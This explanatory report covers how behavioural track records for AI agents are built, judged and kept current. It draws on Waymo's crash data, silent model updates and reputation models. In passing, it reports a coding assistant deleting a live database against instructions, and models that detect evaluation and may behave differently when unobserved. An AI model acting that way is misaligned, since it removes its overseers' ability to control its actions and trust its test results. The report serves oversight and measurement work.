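# Building behavioural track records for AI agents in bounded and open-ended domains

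## What a behavioural track record is, and what makes a domain bounded

A behavioural track record is a history of what an AI agent did in past tasks, with a judgment of each outcome and the conditions under which it arose. People build one to decide how far to rely on the agent for the next task. Employers make similar decisions using references, and motor insurers using years of claims. The practice is new for AI agents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found that methods for monitoring AI systems in real use, and the vocabulary for discussing them, were still at an early stage.

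An *agent* is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it take actions. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a step, carries it out, looks at the result and continues until the job is done or it needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment the agent runs in. Engineers also call the harness a *scaffold*, meaning the software that gives a model instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Behaviour depends on all four components, so a sound model can still do damage if a tool permits too much.

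The basic unit of a track record is the *episode*, one task from the agent's start to its finish. For example, an airline's agent might settle 400 refund requests a day under a written policy. Each request is an episode in which the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, applies the policy, pays or refuses, and closes the ticket. A reviewer or a checking program then gives the episode an *outcome label*, such as success, failure or rule violation.

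The label has to describe what happened, which may differ from what the agent reported. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a refund, the guide combines checks that a program can make, such as whether the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the payment under a limit, with questions of judgment, such as whether it explained the decision clearly. A useful entry in the airline's record would also note the conditions: the versions of the policy and the agent in use, and whether a human approved the payment.

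### How a record differs from a test score and from trust

A capability test measures what an agent can do on tasks that testers have chosen and set up, often hard ones. Anthropic advises that a capability test should start with a low pass rate, since it targets tasks the agent struggles with, and that a separate "regression" test should check that the agent still handles tasks it has already mastered. In both tests, the mix of tasks differs from what real customers would send.

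Rao and colleagues give further reasons why good results before release may not carry over. Controlled settings leave out much of the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently when they are not.

Being able to do a task is also different from doing it dependably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, repeating tasks, rewording instructions and making tools fail. Accuracy had risen over two years of model releases, but reliability had improved only a little. They argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a weaker one can be very reliable within a narrow range of work. One of their motivating cases is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live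 database despite instructions forbidding it.

Their study also shows that a careful test can measure reliability as well as capability. But a test cannot reproduce the full range of customers, faults and odd requests that an agent meets at work. It can, however, take place before anyone is exposed to harm, whereas a record of real work starts only once the agent is deployed.

Trust is distinct from a track record. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can carry out a task in line with both the stated constraints and the unstated intent. It later describes trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets according to context. A belief and a threshold are different, but both belong to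 one party facing one task, so two organisations can read the same record and decide differently. For example, a hospital checking drug doses would not tolerate an error rate that an airline would accept for small refunds.

A behavioural track record is the evidence on which both are based. If a firm keeps its log private, its agent has a track record but no reputation in the DeepMind sense, because outsiders cannot verify the record.

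Trust can also fail to match the evidence. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less often an agent checked a partner's work once it had a history with that partner. Agents that carried a summary of past games checked far less than agents with the same prompt and no summary, so the history did affect trust. But two failures spread apart left much less lasting suspicion than two in a row, even though the spread-out failures included more recent evidence of unreliability. A manager who keeps the record separate from the decision can at least notice when trust doesn't match the evidence.

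### What people use records for

The most obvious use of a track record is choosing an agent. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which a client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus ten security tasks checked only by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 expert-reviewed security audits at 85%. A single overall score would favour the first agent. The paper proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of work and giving more weight to stricter checks, which would favour the newer agent. It does not test this scheme in a working market, but the objection to a single score doesn't depend on such a test, since skill at debugging is weak evidence of skill at finding vulnerabilities.

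A record can also justify wider permissions. Tomašev and colleagues describe graduated authority, in which agents with little earned trust have transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with strong reputations work with little intervention. Ordinary products already include controls for this. Anthropic, for example, lets users set each kind of action to always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked. The airline might first require a clerk to approve every refund, then drop the requirement for refunds below a certain amount once enough have been correct.

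The third use is pricing risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and researchers, gives a schematic formula for an insurance premium. The insurer multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the sector, and the chance that one fault will affect many customers at once, and adds a profit margin. A track record would supply the probability. Loss data are still scarce, so Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use simulated performance tests in the meantime.

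Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, set insurance premiums for each episode rather than for the product, because the same model may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial one. In their simulated portfolio, premiums based on the product alone differed from the expected loss by about $17,700 on average. Premiums that also took account of the customer, the task and the agent's logged actions differed by $569. They generated the losses with their own rules, because there is no history of closed insurance claims for agents. The dollar amounts therefore mean little outside the simulation, but it is easier to believe that detailed records predict losses better than a product label does.

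Insurers are covering AI agents before long track records exist. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027 the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy that covers, among other things, agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval.

### Five conditions that make a record easy to build

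A *bounded domain* is work where the types of task are known, someone can check the outcomes soon afterwards with little effort, and conditions stay stable. In an *open-ended domain*, new types of task keep appearing, success is partly a matter of judgment, and consequences may take a long time to appear. Five conditions distinguish the two.

**A known population of tasks.** If the airline knows what sorts of refund request it gets and how common each is, it can tell whether its past cases resemble future ones. Xu and colleagues require this for insurance. They want each agent to work in a "defined role", with a fixed category of task and limited permissions, so that its episodes are comparable. This is partly because the more features an insurer needs to describe what an agent might do, the more episodes it needs before detailed pricing beats a flat rate. A role with a short list of tools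 keeps that number finite. A general-purpose agent has no such limit, so they conclude that it is not insurable by itself.

Xu and colleagues accept that prediction may be possible in principle. But they argue that even if software could compress almost any behaviour into a manageable set of features, nobody handling a claim could verify why it had filed an episode in one risk category and not another, and customers could not tell what their policy covered. This is a good argument about contracts, but it leaves open whether a firm could learn something useful about its own general assistant from a looser record.

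**Quick and cheap checking.** Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs and formal code verification among the easiest tasks to check, because a program can confirm the result, and open-ended research among the hardest, because checking it takes expensive labour. Some requests, such as one for a compelling logo, are also hard to check because the result is a matter of taste. Even in well-defined domains, some results are hard to judge. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a simulated flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

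**A bounded domain provides many repetitions.** The airline's agent handles 400 requests a day, which gives 12,000 episodes in a month. An agent that does three-week jobs one after another finishes about 17 in a year. A small number of episodes can still be enough if other evidence is good. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers of nuclear power stations were pricing remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little loss data, and that they have long adjusted premiums based on engineers' safety reports.

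**Stable conditions.** Old episodes are informative only while the agent and its surroundings stay much the same. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They expect tables of past losses to go out of date quickly, so they prefer frequent tests of the current system. But Rao and colleagues describe a gap between tests and real use, so users of a fast-changing agent have to combine past records with current tests, both of which are imperfect evidence.

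A track record has to belong to one identifiable actor that persists. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which an agent's reputation brings it more business, and therefore more to steal. If its controller can abandon the name and return cheaply under another, a good history may even increase the temptation to cheat. In the model, reputation keeps an agent honest only when the lost future business, the cost of starting again and any penalty together outweigh the immediate gain. This is a problem for a buyer in an anonymous online market, but hardly for an airline that runs its own agent.

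Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, and a domain can be bounded in one respect and open in another. Security audits of software, for example, are a recognisable kind of task with an identifiable author, but checking them reliably takes an expert. Driving a taxi through a fixed area comes close to meeting most of the conditions, which is why Waymo's driverless cars could build up a substantial record. Managers can also make work more bounded, for instance by splitting it into parts that are easier to check.

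### Two examples

The airline's refund agent is the bounded example. The open-ended example is a general assistant, also invented, that runs a small firm's purchasing, correspondence, hiring and software for weeks at a time. The owner gives it broad aims, such as keeping the workshop supplied or filling a vacancy, and it works out the steps.

| Condition | Airline refund agent | General assistant |
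|---|---|---|
| Known population of tasks | High: refund requests under one policy | Low: new kinds of task keep turning up |
| Quick and cheap checking | High: a clerk can compare most payments with the policy in minutes | Mixed: an invoice is easy to check, a new employee takes months to judge |
| Many repetitions | High: 400 a day | Low: a few long jobs at a time |
| Stable conditions | Fairly high, until the policy or the agent changes | Low: suppliers, staff and software can change during one job |
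| One identifiable actor | High: one agent, run by the airline | Mixed: the owner, employees and outside services share in the results |

The ratings don't show how boundedness varies within each domain. A volcanic eruption could fill the refund queue with claims that nobody imagined when the policy was written, and the airline's domain would be much less bounded that week. The assistant reorders printer paper every month, and that task could support an ordinary track record. It is also hard to say where the assistant's episodes end. A vacancy is filled on the day someone signs a contract, but the owner will not know until much later whether the assistant chose well.

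### Failure rates and confidence intervals

The simplest figure from a record is the *failure rate*, which is the number of failed episodes divided by the number of labelled episodes. If reviewers check all 400 refunds from one day and find 12 wrong, the failure rate is 3%.

The same agent might make eight mistakes on another day, or seventeen. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from the sample to allow for this chance variation. If analysts drew many separate samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true long-run failure rate. For 12 failures in 400 refunds, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. For 360 failures in 12,000 refunds, the failure rate is still 3%, but the interval narrows to between 2.7% and 3.3%.

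Gatta and colleagues draw the same distinction in economic terms. They separate a reputation's level (how favourable it is) from its maturity (how much evidence supports it), and assume that customers care about both. The general assistant's reputation would take a long time to mature. If it failed one of its first ten jobs, its failure rate would be 10%, with an interval from roughly 2% to 40%, so its owner couldn't tell whether it was very good or very bad.

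The interval accounts only for chance in which episodes were sampled. It does not account for reviewers who label wrong refunds as right, or for policy changes after the sample was taken. If the airline changed its refund rules, twelve thousand refunds under the old rules would still give a narrow interval, but it would measure the agent's performance on work it no longer does.

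## A finished record in a bounded domain: driverless taxis

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis. Its safety record is the fullest public example of a behavioural track record for an automated system. As of late November, the latest update was the one Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

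On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They were in about 183 such crashes, while the human rate predicts about 1,024. The comparison uses a crash count and a mileage for each side, and the people who produce those numbers make many decisions that could change the result.

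### What Waymo counts

Waymo takes its crash data from reports it must file by law. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until June 2025, operators had to report any crash that caused property damage, however minor.

The company then sorts the reports by outcome, mainly any reported injury, airbag deployment, and serious injury or death. It counts a crash regardless of who was at fault, and it uses the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of events. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, and the empty bike tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The rider's injuries came from the fall, but Waymo (2025) explains in its data release notes that it includes the crash because human crash databases would include one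 like it. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes in which its car was legally parked, since police data omit such vehicles too.

Waymo has had to revise these rules. Its first injury count omitted crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. It began including them in an October 2024 release, which it credits partly to feedback from two outside readers. The change added four earlier crashes. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury.

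Waymo's crash rate is calculated per mile, not per trip. One taxi trip may last five minutes and another an hour, so the number of trips is a poor measure of how often a car could have crashed. Cars can also crash between passengers, and the mileage includes all driving without a human driver, even when the car is empty. No national rule requires companies to disclose their mileage, so outsiders depend on Waymo's own figure.

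### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Most cars driven by people have no sensors that log every bump, so Waymo has to estimate the human crash rate from official data. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team at Waymo, describes how to divide the number of crashes in police records by official estimates of the miles people drive in the same area. Waymo's current benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates.

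The units have to match as well. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed cars. A taxi company logs each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed cars among human drivers. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so an analyst who used the crash rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

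Waymo then makes two adjustments that raise the human crash rate. One accounts for where its taxis drive, since they spend much of their time in dense districts, where human drivers also crash more often. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its taxis drove there. This corrects for *case mix*, the proportions of easy, hard and risky work in a record. On data through July 2024, this correction raised the human benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes.

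The other adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes, so dividing the police count by 0.68 gives an estimate of the total and raises the human rate by almost half. Waymo applies this correction to its any-injury benchmark but not to its benchmarks for airbags or serious injuries. It acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate, that reporting may differ between cities, and that a confidence interval for the estimate would be hard to calculate.

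Waymo's advantage would be smaller without the adjustments to the human crash rate, but it would remain. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Removing the local weighting too would leave an advantage of about 66%, if that weighting still adds 29%.

### Serious injuries and types of crash

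Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. That is 95% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%, calculated from those two numbers. The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists Atlanta as having 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

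The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 predicted, and in two single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72. They were in 88 rear-end crashes, against 169 predicted, a reduction of only 48%. A car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed driverless crashes from several companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

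### The insurance institute's independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the opposite approach to unreported crashes, leaving the police data on human drivers unchanged and removing the minor crashes from the driverless data.

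The three researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then read each written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three had to agree. They judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved a Waymo car without a driver.

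Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The judgments about reporting are subjective, but they can be checked against the federal data, which show police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable, 42% of those they called possibly reportable and 16% of the rest.

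Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% higher than the human rate. That result comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes by its own benchmark.

San Francisco raises a harder problem, because the two teams disagree about how often human drivers crash there. The table gives each team's estimate of human drivers' injury crashes per million miles. The middle column shows Waymo's estimate without its correction for unreported crashes, which Teoh and colleagues did not use.

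| City | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two estimates are nearly the same. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high. Geography probably explains part of this difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its taxis are busiest. The official data are also questionable. Many Californian crash records lack coordinates, and the mileage estimate for the region jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by its own benchmark and 76% fewer in the institute's study. Both reductions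 are large, but the exact percentage for that city is uncertain.

The institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he warned in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". NHTSA designed the system mainly to find defects. Companies file several records for one crash, describe damage in vague terms and black out parts of their accounts. Teoh and colleagues consider reading every account by hand unsustainable. They want one main record for each crash, standard codes for damage and injury, and compulsory mileage reports by month and place.

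Jang used an AI model to read the accounts and measured how much they leave out. Among crashes where a company had named a police agency on the form, the model classified 46% as not reportable because the written account never mentioned the police.

### Limits and objections

Waymo's benchmark covers only ordinary streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides a freeway benchmark for later use. Freeway incidents have already shown why the restriction matters. According to Сега's Bulgarian news report *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), California barred the company from the state's freeways in November 2026, after three cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every city.

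AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo's recall filing lists eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. A crash rate would omit all eleven, even on roads that the benchmark covered. Early warning therefore requires logging rule violations and near misses as well as crashes.

The record also includes little driving in snow, because the cities where Waymo operates get little of it, so it can't be used to predict how the cars would handle a northern winter. Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the official mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if taxis do more of their driving then, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

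Waymo pools its miles across many versions of its software and hardware. The recall alone covered 4,488 vehicles running two generations of the driving system. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for each version, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It also evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Combining these evaluations with a pooled crash rate is reasonable, but a bad release could go unnoticed in the pooled rate for some time.

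Deaths are so rare that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report a statistically significant death rate, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides fatality benchmarks for 50 urban areas. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from reconstructions and cannot replace data from driving on real roads.

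Some critics object to using the average human driver as the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it is measuring how its cars affect current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. As a partial substitute, it can offer a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars. Teoh and colleagues regard both standards as legitimate and add that beating human drivers does not by itself make a system safe.

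Professional drivers might be an even fairer comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services in San Francisco as its benchmark, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator. Waymo would welcome such a benchmark but finds no public data on professional drivers that cover the full range of crash outcomes.

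The most substantial objection is that many driverless cars are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Jang found that 66% of the more serious crashes involving human-driven vehicles injured someone, compared with 28% for driverless vehicles and 44% for driverless vehicles with people aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles.

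Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its better argument is that airbags fire whether or not a car is occupied, and it also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag fired. Even if its cars were empty for half of their miles and all its injury crashes were divided by the other half alone, its rate would be about 1.3 per million miles, little more than a third of the human rate.

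### What made the record possible, and what it took

Taxi driving does well on four of the five conditions for a bounded domain. The population of tasks is known, because the cars make the same kind of trip within a fixed service area. Checking is quick because injuries and fired airbags are hard to miss, although Waymo has to wait for police reports on the serious cases. The task is repeated very often. Waymo had covered just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and added about 50 million in the following three months. Finally, one company operates the whole fleet under its own name and answers to a regulator for it.

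Conditions were only partly stable, because the software, the cities and the rules of measurement all changed. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, and Waymo had to drop its comparison with human drivers for all crashes that caused property damage, because no human data followed the new rule. It could keep the injury and airbag comparisons because operators still had to report every crash that injured someone or set off an airbag.

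Even under these conditions, the record took a long time to build. The public driverless service in Phoenix began in 2020, eleven years after the project started. Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, with two collisions of the kind that people report to police, too few to support a firm conclusion. The miles were also expensive. Writing in the Verge about the record at 170 million miles, Hawkins noted that Waymo had been seeking more than $15 billion from investors, though that money was for the whole business.

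California has required crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required them since 2021. When Cruise, a rival that has since stopped driverless operation, failed to report fully on a crash with a pedestrian, NHTSA enforced its rule through a consent order. But companies can keep their mileage private. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, another operator, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without mileage figures.

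## Deciding which system the record belongs to

Waymo's pooled miles are better evidence of how safely the company runs and updates a fleet than of how safe any one version of its driving system is. Anyone who starts a record for an AI agent also has to decide which episodes belong to one agent. If the definition is broad, many of the episodes come from a system that no longer exists, but a narrow definition may leave too few episodes to be useful.

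A product's name isn't enough to identify the system a record belongs to, because the company can change the model behind it. Developers use the name "deepseek-chat" to request a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek put ten successive releases behind that name over nineteen months.

### The parts that can change

An agent's behaviour can shift when its model, scaffold, standing instructions, tools, memory or permissions change. The model's name identifies only the first of these. Abraham and Bucknall also count changes to safety filters, the computation allowed per request, and the rules that decide which model handles a request.

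Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in spring 2026 without any change to its underlying models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make responses faster. On 26 March, it released an update that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April, the company added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final response, which harmed its coding. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. They did not affect developers who used the same models directly through the company's programming interface (API).

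The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation at first. Detailed logs helped reveal a pattern. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching code before editing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in that analysis, but a log of actions can reveal a change sooner than a success rate would.

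### Changes that nobody announces

A *silent update* is a change in a system's behaviour that its provider doesn't disclose. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one described in its safety evaluation. Such a check is feasible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a different label.

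Customers can also look for changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or piece of a word), and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average of each 24 readings with that of the next 24 and flagged only jumps far outside a service's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be more stable.

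No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also works only where the service returns probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by using prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model changes which reply is more likely.

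A well-known decline in GPT-4's coding performance is evidence that updates matter, but not that this update was hidden. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and says this happened without a change of version. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the original study openly compared different versions.

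### New record, retest or no action

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a provider releases a new model version, the organisation should suspend the agent, discard its behavioural baseline and reinstate the agent only after fresh validation. This strict rule makes sense where an error would have very serious consequences. But under it, an agent that gets a new model every few months would never build up much of a record.

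Abraham and Bucknall suggest that regulators require a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capability, new documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and at least disclosure after any change of component. A record-keeper can similarly grade changes by how far each could alter what the agent reads, decides or does.

| Change | What to do with the record |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model, or a rebuilt scaffold | Start a new record and carry over old evidence at a discount |
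| New instructions, tools, memory handling or reasoning effort | Retest before relying on the old record |
| Wider permissions | Keep the record for the old actions and start one for the newly permitted actions |
| Changes that cannot reach the agent, such as a new layout for the reviewers' screen | Note the date and carry on |

The last category should be small. Anthropic's memory change was supposed to be a simple efficiency measure, and it passed code reviews and automated tests. Changing one thing at a time also helps. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, rates changing the model and instructions at the same time as the riskiest case, and advises testing each change separately before testing them together.

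### Discounting old evidence

A new record need not start from nothing. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulate a labour market in which agents bid for work and clients can see their reputations. The market keeps two running totals for each agent and type of task: *r* for success and *s* for failure. After each job, it scores the work with a number *y* between 0 and 1 and updates both totals:

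new *r* = λ × old *r* + *y*

new *s* = λ × old *s* + (1 − *y*)

reputation = (*r* + *W* × *a*) ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes old evidence fade faster. The starting guess *a* stands in for evidence about a newcomer and has the same weight as evidence from *W* jobs.

Chiu and colleagues multiply the weights of past jobs by λ after every job. At 0.85, the value in one of their simulations, the total weight of all past jobs never exceeds that of about 6.7 undiscounted jobs. That may suit simulated workers who keep acquiring skills, but it would discard most of an airline's evidence about a stable refund agent. The airline can adapt the method by keeping λ at 1 while the agent stays the same and applying a lower value once each time the agent changes.

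Suppose the refund agent has made 1,000 correct decisions and 30 wrong ones when the airline installs a new model. With λ set to 0.2, the 1,000 successes count as 200 and the 30 failures as 6. If *a* is 0.5 and *W* is 2, the reputation falls only from 97.0% to 96.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate widens from 2.0–4.1% to about 1.3–6.2%. New evidence also carries more weight. If the new version gets 10 of its first 100 refunds wrong, its reputation falls to 94.5%, compared with 96.4% without the discount.

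The 0.2 is a judgment, which the airline can base on earlier updates, choosing a higher value if past model changes hardly affected the failure rate. But a single discount applies equally to every kind of request. If the new model mishandles only refunds in foreign currencies, the 200 inherited successes will make the fault harder to detect.

### Re-running old cases

The airline could find that fault sooner by giving both versions a fixed sample of old requests, with payments switched off. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome for the same request:

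*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. Drift can be an improvement, so *D* is mainly useful for finding cases for someone to inspect. The airline also has to check correctness, because some errors don't change *D*, such as when both versions approve a refund but the new one pays the wrong amount.

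A retest that finds no significant difference doesn't prove the versions are equivalent, because a small sample will miss most differences. In an *equivalence test*, the airline first decides how large a difference it could tolerate, say two percentage points either way. It accepts the new version as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Suppose the airline re-runs 500 requests. The new version gets eight wrong that the old one got right, and six right that the old one got wrong. It is 0.4 percentage points worse, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 points worse to 1.1 points better, so it passes. With only 100 requests, of which two became wrong and one became right, the interval would run from 4.4 points worse to 2.4 points better. The airline would have no strong evidence that the new version is worse, but it couldn't claim that the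 two versions are equivalent.

Since the same agent can respond differently to the same request, the airline should also run the old version twice and see how often its responses differ. The airline has to do this while the old version is still available. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September.

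An agent can pass a fixed sample of cases and still have regressed on cases the sample doesn't cover. Anthropic tested its word limits for several weeks and found no regressions, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. A replay of short, uninterrupted requests would also have missed the memory bug, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. *RADE* therefore recommends adding fresh, unfamiliar cases to the fixed sample. Replacing some of the fixed cases from time to time also makes it harder for a developer to tune an agent to the test.

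### When a new name costs almost nothing

In an open market, an owner can escape a bad record by registering the agent under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem on the early internet. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1, but if only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1.

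If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who has just cheated. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Established players can protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have earned better treatment. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than this.

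Gatta and colleagues include the same escape in their market model. An agent's reputation has a level and a maturity, each scored from 0 to 1, which together determine how much money customers entrust to the agent. Each period, the controller can run the agent honestly and collect a fee, or steal a large share of the money, pay a fixed cost and start again with almost no reputation.

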